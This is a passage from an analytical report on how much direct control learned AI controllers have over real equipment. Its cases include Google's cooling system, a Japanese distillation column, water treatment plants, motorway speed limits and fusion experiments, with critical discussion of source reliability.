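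### The record after 2018

There is little public information about Google's system after the 2018 announcement, and the trade magazine Electronics Cooling (2018) reported that much of the company's data was unpublished. Luo and colleagues treat the data-centre controller as earlier work and do not update its results.

Data Centre Magazine (2026) describes the system as running across Google's global fleet, but its account is doubtful. It dates the fleet-wide deployment to 2016, when staff at a couple of sites were still entering the system's recommendations by hand. It also reports a 15 per cent improvement in PUE, while DeepMind had claimed a 15 per cent cut in PUE overhead, the part above 1. At a site with a PUE of 1.12, DeepMind's claim would mean a fall to about 1.10, while the magazine's would mean a fall to 0.95, which is impossible because a building cannot use less energy than the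 computers inside it.

Another common error is to credit the 40 per cent to direct control. Index Ventures' *Compute is king* makes it when explaining the firm's investment in Phaidra, which Gao and Panneershelvam founded with Katherine Hoffman in 2019. Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026) calls the 2016 result the industry's best-known benchmark and warns that reported savings may be a poor guide to what operators could achieve at their own sites.

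Researchers also disagree about what kind of system Google has. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) declines to count it as reinforcement learning until a public primary source rules out predictive control. The similarity Luo and colleagues report is some evidence that it is reinforcement learning. The label hardly matters for measuring actuation authority, since both kinds of controller would rely on neural networks fitted to data.

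Google probably still uses some form of the system. But the company does not appear to have published how many sites the system covers, which equipment it is allowed to control or how many hours it runs, so nobody outside Google could calculate the system's authority share.

The people who built the approach have meanwhile spread it. GeekWire reports that Phaidra has been testing and deploying a cooling strategy with the cloud provider CoreWeave and the data-centre operator Applied Digital. Phaidra also sells an assistant built on a language model that helps technicians find and fix faults, according to *Semantic Blindness*, a talk by two of its staff (Singh and Levstik, 2026).

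### The butadiene column at Yokkaichi

Butadiene is a raw material for synthetic rubber. At Yokkaichi, a distillation column separates it from other hydrocarbons with similar boiling points, using waste heat from elsewhere in the plant, supplemented by steam. Operators had to keep the liquid in the column at a steady level while using as much of the waste heat as they could. Rain or a sudden change in temperature could upset the balance, and neither PID loops nor predictive control had handled these disturbances, so operators adjusted two valves by hand about every 15 minutes. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS, explained this at a 2026 conference covered in Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

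The control-systems supplier Yokogawa proposed a trial, which began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. The plant then belonged to JSR, whose rubber business became ENEOS Materials in April 2022. Yokogawa (2022) and Sakura give the sequence:

1. Engineers built a simulator of the column and trained the controller on it.
2. They compared the controller's choices with past data, including its responses to problems, and then with live data. They also asked whether veteran operators were satisfied, and returned to training if they could not explain its behaviour.
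3. For six months, operators reviewed each recommended valve setting and typed in the ones they accepted.
4. From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the controller moved the valves itself for 35 days, or 840 hours, without a manual takeover or any product outside specification.

At one adjustment every 15 minutes, operators would have had to make about 3,400 rounds of manual changes over those 840 hours. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff remembers several phone calls from operators asking whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The operators had already watched its advice for months, but evidently still had some doubts at first.

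After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and ran for almost a year. Yokogawa (2023) announced on 30 March 2023 that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the controller. By the time of Sakura's talk, the controller had been in routine use for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, and he attributed no problems to the model.

The companies' accounts differ on whether the model was revised after a shutdown. In the 2023 announcement, they cite the fact that the same model could stay in use after changes to the plant during a shutdown as a sign of robustness. According to the later interview, a new version, revised with data from the plant, began operating after the shutdown in April 2022. Both accounts could be true if the old model would have worked and the engineers chose to improve it, or if the accounts refer to different shutdowns. But someone who read only the 2023 announcement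 would probably not expect a revision.

The controller at Yokkaichi has more direct control than Google's because it sets valve positions, while Google's writes setpoints. Rule-based limits constrain the valve positions, and the existing alarms and interlocks remain active. Operators can also switch the AI off and return to ordinary control. Plant staff say the model works within 5 per cent of the target level, and they would like to narrow that to 2 per cent. The companies have not said what the valve limits are.

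The best-known result is a 40 per cent reduction in steam use and carbon dioxide emissions compared with manual control. According to a footnote to the 2023 announcement, the baseline is only the steam the plant previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that had been a tenth of the unit's steam use, the total would have fallen by 4 per cent. The companies do not say how the controller would compare with a newly designed conventional one.

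An earlier project shows how much the saving depends on how efficient a plant already is. In 2020 Yokogawa used the same algorithm to run heating and ventilation at its own semiconductor plant in Komagane, where engineers had already spent years reducing gas consumption. Kanokogi, one of the algorithm's inventors, reports a saving of 3.6 per cent.

By 2023 ENEOS Materials was planning to look for other uses for the method, and staff at Yokkaichi have said they want to try it on polymerisation, a harder downstream process. Sakura's 2026 talk was still about the original column. The controller had been reliable for four years, but he described it as operating the same two valves.

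### How the algorithm learns

The algorithm, factorial kernel dynamic policy programming (FKDPP), is a form of reinforcement learning. The software tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually builds a policy, a rule that maps each set of sensor readings to an action. For the column, a suitable reward would rise as the level approached its target and fall as steam use increased. The Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed FKDPP with Yokogawa. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the institute, considers the design of the reward the key to the whole method.

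"Dynamic policy programming" limits how far the policy may change at each update. The algorithm looks for the policy that maximises

expected reward − (1/η) × difference from the current policy

where η is a constant. A small η makes each departure costly, so learning proceeds in small steps and a few misleading trials cannot wreck a policy that already works.

The "kernel" is a measure of similarity. It lets the software estimate an action's value in a new situation from similar situations it has already tried, so it needs fewer trials.

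"Factorial" means that the algorithm splits a decision about many valves into parts. Four valves with ten positions each have 10,000 combinations. Treating each valve as a separate factor leaves 40 options to evaluate, although the algorithm must still learn to coordinate the valves. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control* (Zhu, Takami and colleagues, 2022) combines this splitting with an approximation of the kernel that takes less computation, to handle even larger plants.

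Kanokogi reports that FKDPP needed only about 30 trials in a simulated vinyl acetate plant with nine sensors and four valves, while reinforcement learning can take millions. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *Online Exclusive Technical Q&A* (2022), he attributes the low number partly to knowledge of plant control that Yokogawa built into the algorithm. Engineers class it as "model-free", meaning it learns from trials without using equations for the plant. At Yokkaichi, however, the trials ran in a simulator, so mistakes in the simulator could have carried over into the policy. The comparisons with real data and the six months of advice were ways to catch such mistakes.

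### Later cases in oil and gas

Yokogawa (2025) announced in October that several FKDPP agents were directly controlling acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. Raw natural gas often contains the acid gases hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide. A removal unit typically washes them out with a liquid amine solution, then heats the solution with steam to drive them off so the solution can be reused. Too little amine or steam would leave the natural gas impure, while too much wastes energy.

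Yokogawa trained the agents on a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the plant's existing control system and its safety functions. It extended their control in three phases until they ran the core of the unit. Initial results showed that amine and steam use fell by 10 to 15 per cent, electricity use fell by about 5 per cent and the unit needed much less manual intervention, though the detailed evaluation was still under way.

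Fadhili matters because it extends the method from one column with two valves to coordinated control of the core process in a unit at a large gas plant. But the public account is much less detailed than the one from Yokkaichi. It gives no dates for the three phases, no operating limits and no list of valves or setpoints, and it does not mention a period when operators approved each action. The Aramco executive it quotes talks about industrial AI in general and gives no measurements from the plant.

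Oil Review Middle East's *Aramco highlights its AI leadership at World Economic Forum* reports that Aramco's chief executive said in January 2026 that the company had 500 uses for AI and had moved 100 of them from pilot to deployment. These figures cover all kinds of AI and don't show how many uses involve closed-loop control. Most could be forecasting or inspection software. It is still hard to find closed-loop cases in refining and petrochemicals for which the operator gives dates and limits.

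| Site | What the system moves | Published limits | Advice | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google data centres | Cooling setpoints | Operators' limits, checked in the cloud and on site; no values | 2016 | Results from September 2017; announced August 2018 |
| Yokkaichi column | Two valve positions | Rule-based limits and interlocks; level within 5% of target | Six months before direct control | From January 2022, apart from shutdowns |
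| Fadhili gas plant | Acid gas removal; devices not named | Existing safety functions; no values | None reported | By October 2025, in three phases |

### Who publishes, and about which plants

A company that switches off a disappointing controller has little reason to announce it. Suppose 100 plants try learned control and 40 succeed. If a quarter of the successes and one in thirty of the failures become public, readers will see ten successes and two failures. The apparent success rate would be 83 per cent, but the true rate would be 40 per cent. Nobody knows the real publication rates, so readers cannot correct for them.

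Published reports are also likely to miss later cutbacks to successful systems. Google announced when its system took control, but a company would be unlikely to issue a press release if it later narrowed such a system's permissions or ran it for fewer hours. A cumulative count of published cases can therefore only rise, even if some of those systems have since been cut back.

Suppliers also write much of the published evidence. Yokogawa sells the technology used at Yokkaichi and Fadhili, and it sponsored Control Global's coverage of Sakura's talk. JPT is an independent outlet, but its *Artificial Intelligence Autonomously Controls Plant for 35 Days* closely follows the companies' 2022 announcement, so the two count as one source. Yokogawa based its 2022 claim of a world first on its own survey and limited the claim to AI that directly changes valve settings or similar outputs in chemical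 plants. That definition leaves out the neural networks that adjusted power-station boilers in the 1990s.

Some details are more credible because they do not help the seller. Yokogawa gained nothing obvious by publishing the operators' nervous phone calls, and a saving of 3.6 per cent is less useful for marketing than one of 40 per cent. Google also admitted that it had restricted its system at the expense of savings.

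Site selection is a separate problem that even completely honest reporting would not remove. Sakura said his team avoided processes that PID or predictive control already handled well and looked for one with frequent manual work, useful data and a clear objective. This was sensible engineering, but it made a large improvement over the baseline more likely. Google's sites were favourable in another way, since Luo and colleagues note that cooling demand in its data centres tends to be relatively stable. A plant with good conventional control, poor sensors or erratic demand could have much less reason to let the same software control its equipment.

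## Case reports from electricity grids, water networks and traffic signals

ENEOS and Google could each decide alone to put a learned system in charge, because ENEOS owns its distillation column and Google owns its cooling plants. Electricity grids, water networks and roads often have several owners, public authorities set many of the operating rules, and a mistake in one place can affect people far away. Learned systems nevertheless control chemical dosing at a few water works and post speed limits on an American motorway. On electricity grids, the best-documented systems of 2025 and 2026 forecast, plan and recommend, while people or conventional software issue the commands.

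### Forecasts, plans and commands on the grid

A grid operator has to keep generation equal to demand from moment to moment. On the transmission network, which carries bulk power over long distances, many operators use software that solves a problem like this every few minutes:

choose each power station's output to minimise total cost, subject to total output = forecast demand and to the limits of the stations and lines

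The demand forecast may come from a learned model, while engineers write the optimiser's equations and limits. Suppose the model forecasts 1,050 megawatts for a region that will use 1,000. The optimiser would order 50 megawatts too much, and other controls would have to correct the surplus. The forecast would have changed the power stations' output without anyone approving it. The model still has no actuation authority, because the optimiser determines which stations change output and by how much. This arrangement is best recorded separately, as a learned input to a conventional command, because otherwise any grid with a machine-learning demand forecast would count as under learned control.

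The Yalong River base in Sichuan, south-west China, combines hydropower, wind and solar power. In July 2026 its operator, Yalong Hydro, launched what Huawei (2026), one of its partners, calls China's first AI model for running all three together. The platform forecasts the weather and river flow, schedules the reservoirs alongside the wind and solar plants, supports maintenance and manages risk in the power market.

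The schedules go to people, and the work described here is planning that staff do before anyone moves a gate. According to Xinhua's *AI-driven green energy helps secure China's summer peak power supply* (2026), the model calculates how the river basin will generate electricity over the next few dozen days and produces several operating scenarios "for decision-makers". In a November report by Wang (2026), *China leverages AI to accelerate power sector's intelligent transformation*, an official at the company's control centre says that collecting weather data, revising the inflow forecast and checking the operating plan used to take one to two hours and now take about ten minutes. The official also says the forecasts are about 5 per cent more accurate.

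The model is probably in advisory mode, although one account suggests direct control. OneStop ESG's *China Unveils AI Model Extending Hydropower Forecasting From 10 to 60 Days* says it "adjusts reservoir operations in real time", but Huawei does not mention any commands to generating units, which it had good reason to advertise. The confusion may come from the model's use of live data. TaiyangNews' *China Solar PV News Snippets* reports that it can read measurements from solar inverters, wind turbines and hydropower equipment, but a connection that can read from a turbine may not be able to send it commands.

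The distinction greatly affects any count. TaiyangNews reports the base's commissioned capacity as 23 gigawatts ("10-gigawatt" is a size class). An analyst who took the launch announcements at face value could count all 23 gigawatts as part of the share of China's grid controlled by learned systems, but the correct figure is probably zero.

Other Chinese systems look similar. Huawei describes a model on the Wujiang River that predicts runoff, the water that reaches the river after rain. CHN Energy's 2025 model is meant to support decisions on production, trading and maintenance (Zheng, 2025, *CHN Energy launches world's first large-scale AI model for power generation*). A State Grid employee told Xinhua that devices in Suqian, a city in Jiangsu province, measure and adjust solar output in real time. These devices may well act without approval, but their "intelligent algorithms" could be ordinary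 rules.

### American control rooms

The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy initiative to speed up research with AI. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that its grid projects include tools to manage operations, shorten the studies needed to connect new power plants and support operators in real time. Most of the projects that laboratories have described in detail help people plan or make decisions.

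Argonne National Laboratory has tested GridMind, an assistant that works across separate grid-analysis tools and explains its results. One of the lab's researchers says it "doesn't replace operators" but gives them recommendations. Arizona State University is leading a project to build a scenario-planning tool, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research* (2026). Brookhaven National Laboratory's *From Vision to Reality* describes a neural network that evaluates possible states of the grid and a related system for connecting AI data centres faster.

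These neural networks are useful because they are fast. A conventional simulator solves the physical equations for each scenario, while a neural network trained on the simulator's results estimates the answer for new scenarios without solving the equations. If the simulator took 10 seconds per scenario, 10,000 scenarios would take about 28 hours. A neural network that took a hundredth of a second per scenario would finish in under two minutes, and engineers could then run the worrying cases through the full simulator. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for the Power Grid*, from the US national energy laboratory NLR, describes using this approach alongside detailed simulation and human review.

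California's grid operator, CAISO, uses an AI tool in its daily work. Owners of lines and power stations must ask CAISO before taking equipment out of service. Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot* reports that a generative AI platform called Genie gives operators recommendations as they vet these requests. The supplier's vice president says California will be the first state to "actively manage power outages with AI", but in the pilot the operators still process the requests.

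The American and Chinese systems therefore leave people in much the same position, and differ more in how widely companies have deployed them. The Yalong model works at one of China's largest energy bases, while most of the Genesis projects are still research. Some may become operating tools, including a $14.2 million project to improve grid management that Brookhaven leads with Long Island's public utility (Harrington, 2026, *Brookhaven Lab leads artificial intelligence project for energy grid innovation*).

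### Switches and batteries

When a tree falls on a local power line, a breaker cuts off the whole line. Automatic fault isolation then locates the damaged section, opens the switches on either side of it and reconnects the rest, using a neighbouring line if necessary. If a line has four sections of 500 homes each and the fault is in the second, this could restore power to 1,500 of the 2,000 homes before a repair crew arrives.

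Conventional schemes respond to grid faults with fixed logic, so they are automated but involve no learning. A learned model could estimate where the fault is, but it would control switches directly only if its estimate could open them without a dispatcher's approval. The term "self-healing grid" is used for both arrangements, so it does not indicate which one a utility has.

Operators of grid batteries make money by charging them when electricity is cheap and discharging them when it is expensive. Prices can change every few minutes, which leaves little time for a person to approve each charge or discharge. A common design combines a price forecast, which may be learned, with a conventional optimiser that schedules the battery. A learned forecast in this design influences the command but does not issue it, as with transmission dispatch.

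At an electric car charging station in Chengdu, drivers can sell power back to the grid at peak times for 2 or 3 yuan per kilowatt-hour. Wang reports that once the cars join a virtual power plant, which coordinates many small devices as one power station, AI will optimise when they charge and discharge, within limits the drivers set, such as the range they need. Nobody could practically approve every change for thousands of cars, so the schedule probably goes straight to the chargers. Wang does not describe the algorithm, however, so it may be an ordinary optimiser rather than a learned system.

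China's virtual power plants could adjust up to 20.4 gigawatts at the end of June 2026. That figure is a maximum and covers all of the plants, whatever software they use, so it does not measure how much power learned systems control.

### Chemical dosing, aeration and pumping

River water contains clay and microbes too fine to settle by themselves. Waterworks add a coagulant, usually an aluminium or iron salt, which makes the particles clump so that they sink or get caught in filters. Too little leaves the water cloudy and may let germs through, while too much wastes chemicals and produces extra sludge.

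Operators cannot see the full effect of a dose until the water has passed through the settling basins, which can take hours, so a controller that waits for the result will respond late. A learned model can instead predict the right dose from the incoming water's cloudiness, temperature and other properties:

coagulant added per day = predicted dose × water flow

At a dose of 20 grams per cubic metre, a plant treating 260,000 cubic metres a day would use 5.2 tonnes of coagulant.

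South Korea has gone furthest in letting such models act. According to slides from the Korea Green Growth Trust Fund (2025), the models make predictions and set controls at each stage of treatment. For chlorine, they predict how long the water will stay in the settling basin and how much chlorine will evaporate, then set the injection rate. They use similar steps to set the ozone rate and the schedules for the filters and sludge collectors. At Yalong, models also turn forecasts into schedules, but the schedules go to a person rather than directly to the equipment.

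The Hwaseong plant, run by the state water company K-water, is the showpiece. Leaders of AWWA, the American water-industry association, visited the plant, and the association then reported that AI runs its main treatment processes, including inlet valves and chemical dosing. Notes from the Tokyo Metropolitan Government describe human involvement in the dosing as "minimal". Contracts for the plant covered automated dosing and real-time pump scheduling, according to Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant Background*.

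These accounts all describe dosing as running in closed loop, though "minimal" could mean that staff still approve some changes. It is less clear whether the scheduling software starts the pumps itself or only proposes when to start them. The Tokyo notes also contain at least one doubtful number. They list the plant's capacity as 260,000 cubic metres a day and the population it serves as about 7,000, which would be 37 cubic metres per person per day.

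K-water planned to introduce the system at 43 plants by 2024, according to the same notes. Aquatech's *K-Water teams up with OpenAI for water management* quotes a 2023 World Economic Forum citation, which says the company was extending the system to more than 40 other sites and had cut chemical use by 19 per cent and power use by 10 per cent. If all those plants now dose without human approval, K-water may have handed control of more equipment to a learned system than any other operator of a public network. But the first figure was a plan and the second describes a rollout still under way, so neither shows how many plants have reached closed-loop mode.

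In Korea, Daejeon announced that an AI-based system for injecting coagulant automatically would be in full operation at its Wolpyeong plant from May 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Daejeon Waterworks Headquarters Begins Full Operation of AI-Based Automatic Coagulant Injection System*. A national research institute later demonstrated its own autonomous treatment controls, according to the same newspaper's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*. Busan plans to build AI infrastructure between the second half of 2026 and 2029, linked to the reconstruction of one of its plants. When learned control is introduced alongside a plant's reconstruction, construction schedules may limit its spread more than the software does.

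A learned system can also gain direct control of a small, existing waterworks. In Drayton Valley, a town in Alberta, Canada, operators used to adjust the coagulant dose by hand. *Drayton Valley Coagulant Dosing Agent*, published by the supplier RL Core, describes a reinforcement-learning system that now changes the dosing setpoints itself, within limits that the operators manage. The town used 13 per cent less chemical and wasted 15 per cent less water when cleaning its filters, according to Alberta Municipalities' *AI Optimizes Drayton Valley's Water Operations*. The supplier describes the system's authority most clearly, and the municipal association confirms that the system adjusts the dose automatically, but neither says how wide the limits are.

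Sewage works offer larger energy savings. Their blowers push air through the water to sustain the microbes that clean it, and operators often leave the blowers on a high setting because adjusting them day and night is difficult. The Korean company SK ecoplant tested automatic AI control in 2024 at a works that can treat 70,000 cubic metres a day. The blowers used 37.2 per cent less energy, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"*. Blowers account for 30 to 40 per cent of such a works' electricity, so the total would fall by about 11 to 15 per cent. The company ran the test itself, and it is easier to save energy when the blowers normally run higher than necessary.

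RL Core has also signed a customer for blower control. In WaterWorld's *RLCore launches reinforcement learning tool for water system optimization*, an executive says simulations predict savings of 15 or 20 per cent but that the company would be happy with 5.

### Advice for traffic engineers

Google's Green Light recommends changes to the timing of traffic signals. It infers from phone movements how a junction's signals currently behave, then suggests small improvements, such as moving five seconds from one phase of the lights to another. City engineers decide whether to make each change. About 20 cities take part, according to Daily Hive's *City of Vancouver partners with Google's Green Light AI program* (2026). Vancouver's pilot began in July 2026, and Google has no connection to the city's signals.

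The lack of a connection is part of the system's appeal. Google says it deliberately kept the system simple so that it could spread to many cities quickly, and that engineers can make a change in as little as five minutes. Jascha Franklin-Hodge, Boston's former streets chief, writes in the Eno Center for Transportation's *Giving Boston the Green Light* that the city started using it within weeks, while a fully integrated system would have taken months or years. Advisory systems can therefore spread much faster than systems that control equipment directly, so growth in the number of advisory systems is a poor guide to how soon direct control will follow.

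Boston has applied recommended timings at more than a quarter of its 900 signal-controlled junctions. Delay at those junctions fell by 13 per cent on average, but the city reversed the changes at about a third of these sites, where they had not helped or had made things worse. That would leave the new timings at roughly 150 junctions or more.

Engineers had reviewed and approved all of these recommendations, and the bad ones were filtered out only after measurements a few weeks later. The review did catch other problems, such as recommendations based on a wrong guess about how a complicated junction worked. Engineers also had to consider things the software ignored, including how long pedestrians would wait near a railway station.

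A system in China comes closer to controlling the lights itself. In *Traffic-R1*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe a small language model that handles ten busy junctions in a large unnamed city. They write in the abstract that it "manages signals" for more than 55,000 drivers a day, but the authorities review and revise its plans for routine traffic before use. It drafts those plans after another model forecasts the next day's flows from 30 days of data. A separate branch responds to incidents in real time, and they do not say whether anyone approves its actions.

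The team alternated the new process with the old manual one each week for six weeks. On weekday afternoons and evenings, the average queue fell from 34.5 to 31.3 and staff time fell from more than two hours to a little over half an hour. With only three weeks of each process, ordinary variation in traffic could explain part of the difference in queues. The saving in staff time is larger, and one would expect it from a system that drafts plans for people to check.

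### Speed limits on Interstate 24

Learned software posts the speed limits on Interstate 24, a congested motorway south of Nashville, Tennessee. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes 67 overhead gantries along 17 miles in both directions. Every 30 seconds, a controller for each gantry chooses a limit of 30, 40, 50, 60 or 70 miles an hour. It bases this choice on traffic speed and density near its own gantry and the next one upstream, and on the limit that drivers will see at the gantry ahead.

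The team trained eight copies of the controller on a simulated seven-mile road, using a reward with three parts:

reward = w₁ × adaptability + w₂ × safety + w₃ × mobility

The first part penalises high limits in congestion, the second encourages a gradual slowdown before a queue, and the third encourages higher limits when the road is clear. The constants w₁, w₂ and w₃ set their relative importance. All the controllers share the same learned policy, so training with eight gantries could serve 67. The team then ran the policy on live data without letting it change the signs. On 8 March 2024, the policy went into closed-loop mode, replacing a rule-based algorithm.

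Fixed rules restrict each choice. Under the national manual on road signs, the limit may fall by at most 10 miles an hour from one gantry to the next as drivers approach slow traffic. If one gantry shows 40, the one before it can show at most 50. Other rules keep the limit close to the speed of traffic, set lower maximums on some stretches and remove sudden one-gantry increases.

*Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) explains that the AI software sends its speed limits to the traffic centre's main software, which checks them and posts them on the signs. An operator monitors the road but does not approve each limit, so the AI software has direct control of the limits. Official descriptions can obscure this by making the software sound advisory. Tennessee calls it a "decision support system", and the U.S. Department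 of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) refers to "recommended actions".

Unusually, public figures allow a rough estimate of the system's time in service. If it ran continuously, making a decision every 30 seconds for each of its 67 gantries, it would make about 193,000 decisions a day, or 70.4 million a year. CPS-VO's *AI-Driven Speed Control System Marks One Year of Safer Roads on I-24* reports 70 million in the first year. The system therefore seems to have run almost without interruption, unless someone calculated the total from the schedule instead of counting decisions in the logs.

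By the best-known measure of the policy's independence, 98 per cent of its choices needed no correction by the later safety rules. That figure excludes gantries with a lower maximum limit, where the rules often correct its choices. With those gantries included, the share was 81 per cent westbound and 87 per cent eastbound, and about three percentage points lower in each direction at peak hours. The 98 per cent figure also counts choices that the 10-mile rule had already narrowed. The corrections are automatic too, so they don't reduce the software's authority, but these details show how much the result depends on rules that engineers wrote.

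The safety benefits are harder to attribute to learning. The U.S. Department of Transportation reports 14 per cent fewer crashes when the variable speed limits were active, from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, but this figure does not compare the learned policy with the rules it replaced. The Tennessee Department of Transportation's *ATCMTD Final Report for the TDOT Artificial Intelligence-Based Decision Support System (DSS)* (2025) found 7 per cent fewer primary crashes in a before-and-after comparison, but the "after" period began in June 2023, almost nine months before the learned policy took over. In a direct comparison of warnings, the learned policy correctly warned drivers of slow traffic 88.6 per cent of the time, a 14 per cent improvement on the older algorithm.

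The software also has less direct control than it would over a valve, because it can slow cars only if drivers obey the speed signs. During training, the team assumed that only 5 per cent of drivers would comply. A bad limit could still cause harm, for instance by failing to warn drivers of a queue.

### Trains

On a typical driverless metro, fixed signalling logic sets how far each train may travel and enforces its maximum speed, and an ordinary controller drives the train within those limits.

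A learned component would control a train's movement if its output reached the motors or brakes. It might choose when the train should coast to save energy, or apply the emergency brake when a camera detects a person on the track. A model that drafts timetables or predicts door failures does not control movement. A railway line's grade of automation does not show whether a learned component controls its trains, so the owner would need to publish where the model's output goes.

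### Why public networks are different

The closed-loop cases each have a single operator and an intermediate step between the system's output and any harm. Dosing takes place inside one plant, and the water usually passes through filters and storage before anyone drinks it. Tennessee's transport department runs the speed signs, and a wrong limit acts only through drivers. In these respects, these cases are more like the single plants at Yokkaichi and Google than like a power grid. With so few cases this is only a pattern, but it fits the way public networks differ from private plants.

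The effects of a mistake spread further in a network than in a chemical plant. Surplus generation in one place affects the frequency of the whole connected grid. In Boston, Franklin-Hodge warns that improving one junction can move the queue to another with less room for it. Green Light does not analyse whole networks, so someone else has to consider these effects. Mistakes at a chemical plant also have knock-on effects, but the plant's owner usually bears most of the loss and can decide whether the risk is worth taking.

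Different parts of a system often have different owners. On the Interstate 24 corridor, the software posts speed limits but only recommends changes to the timing of traffic signals on nearby roads. Nashville and three smaller municipalities are partners in the project, and the software may be limited to recommendations partly because they would have to agree to direct control. If so, making the software more capable would not by itself give it control of the signals.

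Public authorities also set conditions before a system starts. Zou and colleagues say mandatory government oversight prevented them from running their model as they had in simulation. Tennessee's traffic centre required speed limits close to actual traffic speeds so that it could explain them to drivers, even though this ruled out more ambitious ways of smoothing traffic. Boston guarantees people at least 20 seconds to cross a 45-foot road, regardless of traffic. Grid reliability rules add restrictions for electricity.

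Public involvement also improves the evidence. Tennessee had to report on its federal grant, and Boston's former streets chief disclosed that a third of the changes had failed. Private companies rarely publish such detail. The record is still uneven, as the table shows. "Not established" means that the available evidence does not settle the matter, not that no such system exists.

| Sector and system | Actuator | Mode of the learned part | Who approves each action | Scale | Quality of the source |
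|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity: Yalong base | None directly; plans for reservoirs, wind and solar | Advisory, probably | Company planners | 23 GW commissioned | Fair: state news agency and supplier; one weak source disagrees |
| Electricity: Genesis Mission tools | None | Advisory | Operators and planners | Mostly research projects | Fair: laboratories' own accounts |
| Electricity: CAISO's Genie | None; requests to take equipment out of service | Advisory | Grid operators | One pilot | Fair: trade press |
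| Electricity: transmission dispatch | Power-station output | Often a forecast for a conventional optimiser; learned command not established | Varies | Not established | General engineering practice only |
| Electricity: fault isolation | Line switches | Conventional schemes use fixed logic; learned command not established | Nobody, in automatic schemes | Not established | General engineering practice only |
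| Electricity: car batteries, Chengdu | Chargers | Not established | Drivers set limits | One named station | Weak: short news report |
| Water: Hwaseong | Dosing equipment and inlet valves | Closed loop | Little human involvement | 260,000 m³ a day | Fair: visitors' notes, with one doubtful figure |
| Water: Daejeon | Coagulant dosing | Closed loop, from May 2025 | Nobody, as announced | One plant | Fair: city announcement |
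| Water: Drayton Valley | Dosing setpoints | Closed loop | Nobody; operators set limits | One small town | Fair: supplier and municipal association |
| Water: SK ecoplant trial | Blowers | Closed loop | Nobody, as reported | Up to 70,000 m³ a day | Weak: company's own test |
| Roads: Green Light | Signal timings | Advisory | City engineers | About 20 cities | Good: cities and Google agree |
| Roads: Traffic-R1 | Signal timings | Advisory for routine plans; not established for incidents | Traffic authorities, for routine plans | 10 junctions | Fair: developers' paper |
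| Roads: Interstate 24 speed limits | Speed signs | Closed loop | Nobody; software checks each limit | 67 gantries | Good: two technical papers and a state report |
| Roads: Interstate 24 traffic signals | Signal timings | Advisory | People at the responsible agencies | Nearby roads | Fair: state report |
| Rail: driverless metros | Motors and brakes | Fixed logic; learned command not established | Nobody, in normal running | Not established | General engineering practice only |

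## Trials on fusion machines, a research reactor and building cooling

K-water and Tennessee's transport department put learned systems into regular service. In a trial, by contrast, researchers let a controller run real hardware for a limited time, usually while its developers watch, so they can test arrangements that no operator would yet accept as routine. Such trials have covered fusion plasmas, a small nuclear reactor and the cooling plant of two commercial sites.

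### Fusion plasmas

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that it is electrically charged. Its magnets, heaters and gas valves need constant adjustment because small disturbances in the plasma can grow within milliseconds. Conventional controllers already make these adjustments without human approval. A learned controller therefore replaces other software, so its success is weak evidence that operators elsewhere would give up work they now do by hand.

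The best-known early trial took place on TCV, a tokamak in Lausanne, Switzerland. Degrave and colleagues, from DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, described it in Nature in 2022. They trained a neural network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, then used it on the real machine. A conventional controller started each plasma and handed over partway through to the network, which commanded all 19 control coils 10,000 times a second. The network held the plasma in several shapes and once kept two separate plasmas in the machine at the same time. Each plasma lasted a few seconds at most.

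The Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory has since connected learned models to more kinds of equipment at DIII-D, a tokamak in San Diego. Most earlier machine-learning tools for fusion were stand-alone demonstrations, according to Nuclear News' *PPPL develops framework for unifying tokamak ML control models* (2026). The laboratory's framework, PACMAN (Prediction and Control Using Machine Learning), lets many models share sensors, error checks and connections to actuators. On each cycle, it gathers and checks the measurements, runs the models and passes their results to controllers that compute commands. It then caps the commands at fixed limits and sends them to the actuators.

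Rothstein, Farre-Kaga and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, describe five experiments:

| Aim | What the learned model puts out | What computes the command | Equipment | Cycle time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold plasma pressure on target and reduce heat loss | Heating power | The learned model | Particle beams and microwaves | 50 ms |
| Avoid tearing modes, which let heat escape | Probability of a tearing mode | Threshold rule | Microwave mirrors | Under 10 ms |
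| Predict bursts at the plasma's edge | Probability of a burst | Separate algorithm outside PACMAN | None directly | 2 ms |
| Suppress waves driven by fast particles | Strength of the waves | Proportional formula | Particle beams | About 5 ms |
| Match target profiles of density and rotation | Simplified description of the plasma | Predictive optimiser | Beams, microwaves and gas | 20 ms |

A learned model determined the commands outright only in the heating experiment. One network selected, based on the state of the plasma, which of three others would set the power of the beams and microwaves. The profile controller is partly learned because its optimiser uses a model fitted to data. In the other three trials, the models supplied inputs to rules that engineers wrote.

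Some of those rules do little more than compare the model's prediction with a threshold. When the predicted probability of a tearing mode passes 10 per cent, one microwave source changes its aim, and at 20 per cent a second one does too. A false alarm would therefore move equipment almost as surely as a direct command from the model would.

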